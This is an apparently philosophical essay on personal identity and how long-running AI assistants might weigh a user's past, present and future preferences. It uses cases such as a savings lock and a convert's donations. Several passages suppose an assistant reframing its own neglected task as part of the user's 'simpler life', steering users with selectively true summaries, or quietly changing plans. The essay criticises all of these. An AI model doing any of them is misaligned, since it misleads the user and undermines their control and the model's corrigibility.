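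One possible test of whether a change is legitimate is whether the person approves of it afterwards. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) discusses a careful version of this test, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed for government "nudges". Under their proposal, a nudge is acceptable if the person, after learning how it worked, is happy both with the decision and with having been influenced in that way.

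Pettigrew replies by imagining that he is firmly against adopting a child. He values his close friends and the evening club he helps to run. The government secretly uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees to adopt. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad. The nudge passes the test, but it hardly seems compatible with his autonomy. His approval carries little weight because the nudge produced it, and the converted Bob's enthusiasm has the same problem.

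Requiring approval beforehand has the opposite fault of ruling out too many changes. Before adopting a child, Pettigrew doesn't endorse the values he would have as a parent. If only changes endorsed in advance were legitimate, many people who freely choose to have children and are transformed by it would not count as autonomous. Asking which values the person would *prefer* to have doesn't settle the question either, since that preference may change along with the others, and Pettigrew offers no solution.

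Part of the difficulty disappears if the person consents to how they will be influenced rather than to the values they will end up with. Someone can decide to adopt a child knowing that parenthood will change them in ways they can't yet endorse. Diana could tell her trainer on a good day to nudge her when she is tired, whereas Bob made no such request. When tired, she would still be free to ignore the nudge. If the trainer locked her phone instead, she would lose the option she then wanted most. Pettigrew notes that many philosophers think this reduces a person's autonomy. Whether it does here depends on whether autonomy belongs to each self or to the whole person.

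Kanwal and Tran also suggest that an AI should not increase a person's factual errors, whether or not the person approves. This would rule out converting Bob, whatever he thought of it later. It might not rule out the government's emotional blackmail, which could work without any false statements. Limiting the amount of change wouldn't help there either, because an honest conversation about adoption could change Pettigrew's life just as much.

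The connectedness formula does not include these distinctions. Suppose one assistant answers all of Alice's questions about having children, and another hides every article about sleepless nights from her. If she becomes a mother in both cases, with the same connectedness to her present self and the same later ratings, both assistants get the same score.

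## Is a life story a better basis than connectedness?

The formula gives both assistants the same score because connectedness measures how much of Alice remains, not how she changed or what the change means to her. The philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks psychological theories of identity miss something similar. In her view, called *narrative self-constitution*, people become unified by living with an implicit life story that makes sense of their actions and experiences.

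### Living with a story

Schechtman developed the view in her 1996 book *The Constitution of Selves*, partly as a reply to Parfit. She explains it in *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview in the Finnish philosophy magazine *niin & näin*, using the interview itself as an example. She knows that she is a philosopher at a certain point in her career, doing a particular kind of task, and this affects what she writes even though she doesn't recite her biography to herself as she sits down to answer.

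She contrasts stories with psychological continuity in two main ways. First, events in a story differ in importance, and an event's importance may depend on what happens later. Stopping for coffee on the way to work is trivial unless you meet your future spouse there. She argues that the connections in psychological continuity all contribute in basically the same way. (Parfit did suggest giving distinctive connections more weight, but a connection can be distinctive without mattering much to the rest of a life.) Second, following a story requires holding several points of view at once. She thinks people similarly have to see their lives from the viewpoints of their past, present and future selves.

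People can't make a story true by believing it. *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (Mackenzie and Poltera, 2010) describes the two constraints that Schechtman's book places on a life story. Under the *articulation constraint*, people must be able to explain, at least piece by piece, why they act, believe and feel as they do. Under the *reality constraint*, the story must fit the facts, so someone with the delusion that she has killed thousands of people with her thoughts doesn't become a murderer.

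### A convert

Suppose Ruth ran a payday-loan company until she was 40, when she converted to Christianity and closed it. She is now 45 and works as a debt counsellor. She has rejected most of what she valued at 35, so her connectedness to her 35-year-old self is low, say 0.3. Yet she starts with the loan company when she explains why she does her job.

Ruth has some money to give away. She rates repaying her former borrowers at 9 and giving to a hospital at 8. At 35, she would have rated the repayments at −10 and the hospital at 0, because she thought her business was honest. With a weight of 0.3 on her earlier self, value weighting gives the repayments 9 + 0.3 × (−10) = 6 and the hospital 8, so the assistant should recommend the hospital. It would recommend the repayments only if the weight were below 0.1. The formula counts her past self's values against making amends, even though in her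 life story what she did at 35 is the reason to make them.

| What the assistant has to decide | Connectedness | Life story |
|---|---|---|
| How much her views at 35 count | 0.3 times as much as her present views | No number, but she has disowned them |
| Whether an email from a former borrower is important | No guidance | Probably, because she wants to make amends |
| How much to save for her old age | Less if she will change a lot | Her old age belongs to the same life, but there is no figure |

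An assistant that followed only Ruth's present ratings would also choose the repayments, so it doesn't need her story when she has already said what she wants. The story is more useful for the email, because it helps the assistant work out what she would want before she has said anything.

### When someone can't tell their story

Babies and people with severe dementia can't keep track of a life story, so the 1996 view seemed to leave infancy and severe dementia out of a person's life. In *Staying Alive* (2014), Schechtman argued that someone needs this ability to be a *moral self*, who can be responsible for actions and make long-term plans, but not to be a person in the most basic sense.

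Schechtman's later account is called the *person life view*. Bělohrad (2014) explains in *On Schechtman's Person Life View* that a person's life combines the development of their body and mind, their relationships with others, and the customs and institutions that give people a place in society. No single one of these is necessary or sufficient. Other people can also help tell a person's story. Parents talk and sing to a baby as someone at the beginning of a life, and relatives can take a patient's history into account after the patient has forgotten it.

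Under this view, an assistant would have no reason to discount a patient's contented year because she will forget it. But it would still have to decide whether to follow her advance directive. Bělohrad explains that identifying the person only establishes whom the further practical questions are about. Police investigating a fatal stabbing have to find the person who did it before they can ask whether it was self-defence. Similarly, Margo may be the same person who refused treatment before she had Alzheimer's, but that doesn't settle whether her refusal binds her doctors. Her family could continue her story by honouring her old convictions or by protecting the cheerful life she has now.

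### One body and one life

Christine Korsgaard bases the unity of a person on action instead of storytelling. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she grants Parfit, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes a person the same subject of experience over time. She then asks what makes someone one person even at a single moment, given that everyone has conflicting desires.

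Korsgaard answers that you have to act, and you have only one body to act with. If the two halves of your brain sent your limbs contradictory orders, neither could achieve anything until they agreed. She mentions a man with a split brain who tried to hug his wife with one arm and push her away with the other. She also argues that when you deliberate, you think of yourself as choosing among your desires rather than waiting to see which is strongest.

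Korsgaard extends this to a whole life. Careers, friendships and families take years, so anyone who pursues them has to act as someone who will still be there later. She writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She concludes that the idea of a merely present self has no clear content when we think of people as agents. This is a problem for the formula, which starts with the present stage's values and then adds those of other stages. If Alice at 35 is training to be a doctor, much of what she values now is work she will do at 45.

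Korsgaard also thinks some psychological connections matter more than others. A belief that you have examined and endorsed is more your own than one you absorbed in childhood and never questioned. A person can even change drastically and keep the continuity that matters, as long as the change results from her own actions or from reactions for which she is responsible. Ruth's conversion probably meets this standard, but Bob's does not, because his AI turned him into a conspiracy theorist. The formula ranks the two cases in the opposite order, since Ruth's connectedness to her earlier self is only 0.3 and Bob's might be 0.8.

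Korsgaard cares less about how a person changes than about who chooses the change, so someone who wants to be braver could take a drug instead of practising. She leaves aside harder cases, such as people who change after a tragedy. An assistant would create many such cases. Alice, for example, might ask it for advice and come away with an aim she had never considered.

Having to act as one agent doesn't settle what to do when stages disagree. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which citizens create by adopting a way of making decisions together. But states have to choose their voting rules, and some rules give certain votes more weight than others. Today's Fernando and the retired Fernando share one life but want to spend part of the same pension on different things. Korsgaard's argument gives each of them a reason to care about the whole life, but not a way to decide between charity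 and the children.

Agency also doesn't explain much about pain. Korsgaard remarks that physical pain seems to have less to do with which person you are than almost any other mental event does. If Alice is in pain at 95, that is reason enough for an assistant to relieve it, whether or not she still has plans.

### The objection to adding up time-slices

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues use these ideas to criticize formulas that add up the preferences of a person's stages, or *time-slices*. They object that it is hard to decide how to weight the slices. Citing Korsgaard and Schechtman, they add that the formulas ignore the practical unity that makes someone a person and not just a collection of moments.

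The second objection takes up only part of a sentence in a long paper and needs more support. A designer could agree that Fernando is one person and still use weights to settle his conflicts, as a state might use weighted votes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose aligning a general-purpose assistant with an ideal of good assistance instead of its user's preferences. A good assistant would admit that it is unsure what the person values. When two options are hard to compare, it would help the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It would let their values change through reflection, choice or even gradual drift, without manipulating or restricting them. Developers could train assistants on people's judgments of what counts as good assistance, though society would have to agree on the standards.

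Such an assistant wouldn't need to score Fernando's pledge. It could warn him that he may later want the money for his children, then let him decide. This is probably better than invented weights, but it works only while he is available and able to choose. If he later develops dementia and someone must decide whether to honour the pledge, the assistant will need a more specific standard than being helpful.

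### People who don't live by a story

In *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson denies that everyone experiences life as a story, or that everyone should. He distinguishes *Diachronic* people, who naturally feel that the self they are now existed in the more distant past and will exist in the more distant future, from *Episodic* people, who don't. Strawson is Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up to meet him. He knows it happened to the human being he is, but he doesn't feel that it happened to the self who is now remembering it.

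An assistant that tried to serve Strawson's life story would be relying on something he says he doesn't have. But connectedness might not suit him either. He has a clear sense of his own personality and remembers some of his past from the inside, so he could score as strongly connected to an earlier self whom he doesn't experience as himself. He describes his practical concern for his future as within the normal range but at the low end, and it doesn't depend on feeling that his present self will be there.

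Defenders of the narrative view usually reply that the story can be implicit. Strawson worries that this makes the claim trivial. If making coffee involves a narrative because you have to do the steps in the right order, then everyone lives by narratives, but we learn nothing interesting about them. *Towards a constitutive account of implicit narrativity* (2016) argues that the usual appeal to implicit stories doesn't avoid this problem, and proposes treating implicit narrativity as a condition that makes certain experiences possible.

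Schechtman separates two kinds of narrative in her own reply, which Mackenzie and Poltera discuss. To have a *person-narrative*, you need only recognise that you continue over time, that your past affects your present rights and responsibilities, and that your past and present will affect your future. To have a *self-narrative*, you must also feel connected to your past. Episodic people can have the first without the second. This is plausible, but an assistant would learn little more from a person-narrative than that Strawson should keep his promises and pay his debts.

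Mackenzie and Poltera argue that people need a reasonably integrated story to flourish. Their main evidence is the memoir of Elyn Saks, a professor with schizophrenia. During psychosis, her sights, sounds and thoughts stopped fitting together, even within a single moment, which terrified her. She learned to manage the illness partly by accepting it as part of who she is. Her case shows how much harm a loss of coherence can do, but it is weaker evidence that a contented Episodic person would benefit from a story, because Strawson describes no such breakdown in Episodic people.

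### False stories and other people's stories

People can also be wrong about their own stories. Schechtman gives the example of a man who doesn't notice that he is hostile to his brother, although the hostility explains much of his behaviour. She counts the hostility as part of his story, but as less fully his own because he can't explain it. Mackenzie and Poltera object that identity doesn't depend only on self-knowledge. The man lacks control over his hostility, but it may still be central to who he is.

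His assistant might notice the hostility before he does. Suppose he asks it to plan a two-week holiday with his brother, and its records show that every long visit has ended in a quarrel. It will book the holiday without comment if it follows only his story, but might shorten the trip without telling him if it relies only on the pattern. It would do better to tell him about the quarrels and let him decide, because he may be trying to repair the relationship.

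Strawson thinks that almost everyone who lives by a story unconsciously falsifies it to some extent, though not always to look better. One of his examples is John Dean, who testified about his conversations with President Nixon. Tapes later showed that Dean was right about people's basic positions but wrong about exactly what they had said in particular conversations. An assistant with good records could correct such errors, but it couldn't use them to settle whether Ruth is right to be ashamed of her loan company. She and her former partner could agree on every loan the company made and still disagree about whether she should be ashamed.

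Schechtman allows people to interpret the facts differently, but Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, argues that Schechtman treats reality as more self-evident than it is, and so wrongly denies full personhood to many people with psychiatric disabilities. Mackenzie and Poltera suggest that a true account of Saks's life should include the fact that she had a delusion of being a mass murderer, but not the claim that she was one. An assistant that deleted every false belief from its record of her life would lose much of what she had to come to terms with.

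A life story can fit every fact and still serve someone else's purposes. Schechtman acknowledges in *Morality is nothing but a story we tell ourselves* that oppressive "master narratives" can shape how people understand themselves. For example, a woman whose family always told her that girls like her weren't suited to studying might sincerely explain that leaving school at 16 was the natural choice for her. An assistant guided by this story would never suggest a college course. Connectedness has a similar weakness, because a lasting belief that she can't study counts as a link to her earlier self. Korsgaard's distinction between examined and unexamined beliefs is more useful, since it gives the assistant a reason to ask whether she still agrees with her family.

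Giving other people a role in the story can also cause conflict. Ruth's brother might regard her conversion as a breakdown. Schechtman insists that telling a version of someone's story doesn't make it true, but if Ruth later develops dementia and her brother makes her decisions, the assistant may hear only his version.

### Can a story make someone the same person?

In *Narrative and persistence*, Olson and Witt (2019) argue that stories can't explain why a person continues to exist over time. Suppose you are convinced you are Shakespeare reincarnated and have a detailed account of how your years at the Globe shaped your character. If the right sort of story were enough to make you the same person as someone in the past, you would be Shakespeare. The reality constraint could rule this out by assuming that people can't be reincarnated, but that is already a claim about how people persist,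 which is what the story was supposed to explain.

Requiring the story to rest on genuine memories would avoid this problem, but it would imply that you did not exist as a baby, since few people remember anything from before the age of two. Stories also change. Suppose Sigmund first tells stories about himself in 1860, at the age of four, and they go back one year. He must then have begun to exist in 1859. As an adult he tells stories that go back to 1858, so he must have begun to exist in 1858, which is a contradiction. If only the story that goes back furthest counts, Sigmund brings himself into existence in 1858 by telling a story years later. Counting his parents' stories as well could cover his infancy, but his parents might disagree.

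These objections are convincing, but they give an assistant little reason to stop using stories. Strict identity already links every stage of Ruth's life, so her assistant doesn't need a story to establish that she once ran the loan company. Olson and Witt say their arguments leave open whether stories help to make someone the *kind* of person they are, which is closer to the question an assistant has to answer.

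Sigmund's problem returns in another form, though. At 45, Ruth describes her years in the loan business as a wrong she must put right, and she promises to spend the next twenty years repaying people. Suppose she loses her faith at 60 and now says that the business taught her how to run an organisation and that the repayments were an overreaction. People can reinterpret their lives in this way without contradiction. But if her story determines how much force the promise has, the assistant must decide which version to use.

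The choice of reference stage matters for a life story too, because the present self tells it. Ruth at 35 had a different story, in which a religious conversion would have been a disaster. Seeing her life from several viewpoints may make present Ruth fairer to that earlier self, but she is still the one imagining those viewpoints. Stories can also change faster than connectedness. Ruth could reinterpret ten years of her life in one evening, while most of her memories, habits and traits stayed the same.

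### The assistant as co-author

An assistant could ask Ruth for her story or try to write it from her records. Language models can already put the events of a life in order, as Liu and colleagues showed with German survey histories, but the order doesn't reveal what the events meant. A timeline would show that Ruth was baptised in the year she closed her company, but not whether she closed it because of her faith or because it was losing money.

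Scoring the text of her story wouldn't solve this. Some researchers use models to estimate people's psychological traits from their writing, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that, without proper validation, such estimates are only weak approximations that apply in particular contexts. A well-written story is poor evidence too. Strawson observes that almost any human life, however disordered, could be the subject of an outstanding biography, and that even dogs and horses can have excellent ones. So a model could write a moving account of Ruth's life that had little to do with how she lives it. A better test would be whether the story helped the assistant predict which emails she considers urgent more accurately than a plain list of her current preferences did.

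Even an accurate story could change Ruth once the assistant shared it with her. Schechtman notes that people learn to narrate their lives largely by reminiscing with others. An assistant that brings up old photographs, summarises Ruth's year and reminds her why she changed careers would take part in this process. If its objective rewarded it for choices that fit her story, it would also have an influence incentive to adjust the story. For example, if it had neglected to renew her evening class, it could describe the lapse as part of her "move towards a simpler life", and she might come to believe this.

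Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that interactions with chatbots can shift people's goals and reinforce delusional thoughts. They are especially concerned about persuasion spread over many conversations, which is harder to detect than a single attempt. The reality constraint offers limited protection, because an assistant could mislead Ruth with summaries that were entirely true. It might mention every borrower she harmed but none of the employees who loved working for her. She would have trouble noticing the omission if she relied on the same assistant to keep her records.

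## What should a personal agent that runs for years do?

The main AI assistants already keep records about their users. Three pages from the second half of 2026 explain what the assistants store: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| Assistant | What it draws on | How long the company keeps it | What users can do |
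|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | No fixed period; logs of deleted memories may last another 30 days | Correct a summary, delete memories, turn memory off |
| Claude | Topics it saves during chats, such as work, people and preferences | The same period as for chats | Read, edit or delete each topic; pause or reset memory |
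| Gemini | Saved instructions, past chats, connected apps | Instructions until the user deletes them; chats for 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Edit or delete instructions, delete chats, turn memory off |

Users can see much of this, but not all. ChatGPT's summary may omit details, and the sources it shows under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. Deleting a conversation on ChatGPT or Claude doesn't delete memories the assistant saved from it. Deleting a chat on Gemini stops the assistant from using it to personalise replies, but if a human reviewer has already seen the chat, Google keeps a copy without the user's account name for up to three years.

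Claude doesn't save anything about a user's health, religion or politics unless the user turns this on. That protects privacy, but an agent with the same default could miss some of the changes that matter most, such as a religious conversion.

None of these pages explains how the assistant weighs an old preference against a new one. The closest is OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which describes a June 2026 redesign of ChatGPT's memory. A background process updates memories over time, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. OpenAI's internal score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. But most preferences, unlike a trip, have no date. A preference probably keeps its full weight until the user corrects or replaces it, and then loses all of it.

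### A savings lock under four rules

Suppose that Omar, at 30, tells his agent to lock his savings until he is 60 and to ignore any objection he makes before then. At 45 he objects because he wants to open a restaurant. Omar at 30 rates keeping the savings locked at +5 relative to unlocking them, Omar at 45 rates it at −6, and Omar at 75, who would otherwise be poor, will rate it at +35 (all figures here are invented). At 45, his connectedness is 0.4 to himself at 30 and 0.1 to himself at 75.

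| Rule | Weights at 30, 45 and 75 | Score for keeping the lock | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the present self | 0, 1, 0 | −6 | Opens it |
| Equal weight for all stages | 1, 1, 1 | 5 − 6 + 35 = +34 | Keeps it |
| Connectedness weights | 0.4, 1, 0.1 | 2 − 6 + 3.5 = −0.5 | Opens it |
| Connectedness weights, but never below 0.2 | 0.4, 1, 0.2 | 2 − 6 + 7 = +3 | Keeps it |

An agent that obeys only the present self fails Omar at 30, who asked for a lock because he expected to object later. It also leaves Omar at 75 unprotected. Equal weighting protects Omar at 75 very well, but Omar at 45 would have to rate the lock below −40 to get access to his own money.

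Weighting by connectedness gives too little weight to Omar at 75, who has the most to lose and the least in common with the man now asking. The agent would reach the opposite answer if it measured connectedness from the Omar who gave the instruction. If that Omar has a connectedness of 0.05 to himself at 75, the lock scores 5 − 2.4 + 1.75 = +4.35.

A minimum weight keeps the agent from neglecting old age, but it leaves Omar at 45 worse off. The agent's decision also depends on the exact minimum. At 0.11 it opens the lock, and at 0.12 it keeps the lock in place. The arguments for having a minimum are not nearly precise enough to choose between those values.

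All four rules also ignore the fact that Omar gave an *instruction*. Each rule either counts his request at 30 as a rating of +5 or leaves it out. If he had never asked for a lock, equal weighting would still favor withholding his savings by 29 points, and the minimum-weight rule would favor it by 1 point. An agent that followed either rule could lock up people's money without being asked, based on a forecast about their old age. I doubt many people would want such an agent, even if its forecasts were good.

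The weighted rules do respond to urgent needs. If Omar wanted the money for his daughter's operation and rated the lock at −50, the agent would open it under any of them. But the agent has only his word for that rating. If he wants the money badly enough, he will work out that a rating just below −9 is enough under the minimum-weight rule.

A better lock would be an account whose terms restrict withdrawals. The agent could help Omar set one up at 30 and choose exceptions, such as serious illness. A bank would then enforce the terms he had agreed to, so the lock wouldn't depend on the agent refusing him, and a court could settle disputes. The lock would also survive changes of software. ChatGPT has had memory only since April 2024, and OpenAI has already redesigned it twice. Anthropic moved its users to a new memory system in 2026 and gave them until 9 September to export the old one. A thirty-year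 instruction to an agent would have to survive many changes like these.

### Holding people to their old values

Omar's lock affects his money. An agent that keeps acting on old preferences might also affect what he wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a July 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, has a mathematical model of this. In its simplest version, one user has one assistant:

**change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)**

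**change in M = λ(V − M)**

V stands for the user's values and M for the assistant's picture of them. E stands for the values that would serve the user best in their current surroundings. The assistant pulls the user towards its picture with strength α, the user learns from the surroundings at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. If the surroundings change at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing behind them by a fixed distance:

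**lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)**

The paper's simulations use α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05 as standard settings. These give a lag of 40v, twice the lag with no pull from the assistant. The paper also proves that the combined error of user and assistant rises whenever α does, so in this model the best pull is as close to zero as possible.

The user may not notice the problem, because the user and the assistant agree with each other while both fall behind. The distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them is v / λ, which doesn't depend on α. With the standard settings and a drift of 0.002 per step, that distance is 0.02, and under the paper's formula for trust, the user relies on the assistant more than 99% of the time.

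These results depend heavily on the model's definition of utility as closeness to E, which makes the surroundings right by definition and anything that slows a person's adaptation to them harmful. The paper acknowledges that people would do well to resist some changes, such as the erosion of human rights. Similarly, if all Omar's friends start spending their savings, an agent that reminds him of his old plans may be helping him. The model also concerns influence on values, so its results don't count directly against a lock that leaves Omar free to want whatever he likes. The results also come from simulated users, not real ones.

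The paper connects its result to Pettigrew's view that future selves should count, but the formula suggests a simpler remedy, which is to keep up with the present self. If the assistant updates its picture of the user completely at every step (λ = 1), the lag falls from 40v to 22v, close to the 20v of a user under no influence. This removes nearly all of the harm without giving future selves any weight. The paper warns that very fast updating could make the system swing back and forth. It also proposes weakening the assistant's pull whenever the user is far from E, but an assistant could do that only if it could estimate which values suit the user's surroundings.

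### Later approval and deliberate friction

Besides limiting the size of an AI's influence, Kanwal and Tran would have it avoid setting a person's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments and values. They would also have it act in ways the person will endorse on reflection, judged by the person's preferences at the end of the period under evaluation.

Whether Omar endorses the lock depends on when that period ends. At 46 he will probably resent having lost the restaurant, but at 75 he may be grateful. Kanwal and Tran accept that the date matters, and mention that a designer could look for endorsement over a stretch of time or discount later regret. Either change would mean deciding again how much each stage counts. Their paper gives an argument with a mathematical sketch and leaves the choice of tolerances and distance measures to others.

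*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* presents the conflict between present and future selves as a dilemma over whether an AI should satisfy people's immediate preferences or challenge them for their long-term benefit. It gives no discount rate, but it suggests methods such as adding deliberate friction to discourage people from relying on AI so much that their own abilities decline, and using rational persuasion if the user wants it.

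Omar's agent could adapt both. It could make him wait a month before it releases the money, and show him what his income at 75 would be without that money. But applying friction to savings goes beyond the paper's concern with skills, and persuasion is risky because, as the paper points out, people take advice more readily from someone they feel close to. After fifteen years together, a mild remark from the agent might decide the matter for Omar, so it would do better to give him the figures and offer its opinion only if he asks.

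### Identity for authority, connectedness for interpretation

A designer could drop the weights and use strict identity to decide who may log in, consent and revoke instructions. Connectedness would only guide how the agent interprets old instructions and when it asks about them again. Omar at 45 is the person who opened the account, so he could cancel the lock no matter how much he had changed.

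Whether someone has authority must be a yes-or-no question whose answer other people can check. A bank can check a passport but not a connectedness score of 0.4, and there is no sensible score below which a man should lose access to his own account. A high score shouldn't give anyone access either. A simulation trained on Omar's old messages might share more of the values he held at 30 than he does himself at 45, but it shouldn't be able to sign for him.

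This arrangement makes errors less harmful. An agent that underestimates connectedness may empty Omar's pension if connectedness sets the weights, but the same error would only take a minute of his time if connectedness just prompts questions. The agent also has less to gain by changing him, because a lower score wouldn't let it do anything new. People generally want AI systems to be what AI safety researchers call *corrigible*, meaning that they don't resist being corrected or shut down. An agent that obeyed the words "ignore my later objections" would no longer be corrigible by the one person it serves.

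A rule about signatures can use identity because identity is clear and fairly hard to fake. This is compatible with Parfit's argument that identity isn't what matters. He was asking what justifies concern for a future person, and the rule has a more modest purpose.

The more serious objection is that identity can't settle a dispute between Omar at 30 and Omar at 45, since both are Omar. The proposal needs a further rule that the latest instruction wins. That rule has a decent practical case, because only Omar at 45 can still explain himself, hear new information and change his mind again. But it needs an exception for people who can't currently make the decision, as with some medical directives. A man in a manic episode is still the same man, so without the exception his latest instruction would win.

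Even with that exception, nobody could use their agent to firmly bind their future self. This is a real loss if Omar knows at 30 that he gambles. A waiting period would give him some protection, because many impulses fade within a month, though it won't stop a lasting change of mind and probably shouldn't.

An agent that interprets old instructions can also end up overruling the person who gave them. Suppose Omar at 30 set up a monthly gift to his church, "because I want to support what I believe in", and has since stopped attending. If the agent decides that he must now mean a food bank and redirects the money, it has revoked his instruction without his consent. When connectedness is low, the agent should ask him, at least where money is involved.

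Connectedness isn't even a very good guide to when the agent should ask, because the agent needs to know whether the reason for a particular instruction still holds. Omar might change his job, his friends and his religion and still have his original reason for saving. Or he might hardly change at all but lose that reason because he inherits a house. Connectedness is still modestly useful as a prompt to review old instructions whose reasons nobody wrote down.

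### Reasons, review dates and check-ins

Writing the reasons down therefore seems the most useful practical measure. If Omar's note reads "I gamble when I'm stressed", he wanted the lock to hold when he objects during a stressful month. If it reads "I want to retire at 60", and his employer now provides a good pension, he may no longer need the lock. Keswani and colleagues also recommended asking people for their reasons.

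Current products do some of this. ChatGPT and Claude can point to past chats they drew on, and some ChatGPT plans keep earlier versions of saved memories. The companies' pages don't describe a way to attach a reason to a preference. A note giving the reason should be in the user's own words, because an assistant that drafts it may supply a reason the user never had.

An expiry date makes an instruction lapse unless the user renews it. Google's 18-month default applies to chats, when it should apply to saved instructions. If Omar explains an instruction in a chat and saves the instruction separately, Google will delete the explanation and keep the instruction.

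A preference about restaurants could expire silently, but the savings lock shouldn't, because forgetting to renew something isn't the same as changing your mind. It would be better for Omar to review the lock every five years, on a date he picks in advance. An objection he makes then, with no particular purchase in mind, is more likely to reflect a settled view than one he makes on the day he sees the restaurant. Too many reviews would backfire, since people soon learn to click "renew" without reading.

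The agent could also check in after major events, such as a divorce or a new child. Most check-ins would probably find no change, since in Li and colleagues' surveys a clear change in preferences followed only about one new experience in six. So the agent should ask only about instructions that the event plausibly affects. It should also wait a while, because someone's wishes in the week after a funeral may not last.

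The wording of the question also matters. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they read its survival rate rather than its death rate, though the odds were the same. Omar would probably give different answers on the same day to "Do you still want to protect your retirement?" and "Would you like access to your £80,000?" Showing him his original words and then the figures for both choices would be fairer, though no wording is perfectly neutral.

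An agent can't keep every option open, because every choice closes some. Keeping Omar's savings locked rules out the restaurant, and unlocking them may rule out a comfortable old age. Releasing a third of the money might let him start with a food stall and keep most of his savings. Kanwal and Tran would have an agent protect options more strongly the less sure it is of what the person wants. Over thirty years an agent will nearly always be unsure, so following this rule strictly would lead it to discourage mortgages, long training and perhaps marriage. Options are worth most while someone is undecided, and an agent that keeps reopening settled decisions will annoy the person it serves.

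Nobody has tested these measures over the decades they are meant for, because the products are only a few years old. Researchers could test parts of the measures much sooner, for example by comparing how often people regret a withdrawal with and without a month's wait.

For now, when Omar asks for all of the money at 45, the agent should probably make sure that it is really him, show him what he wrote at 30, give him the figures and wait out whatever period he agreed to. If he still wants the money, the agent should release it, even though he may be poor at 75 as a result.
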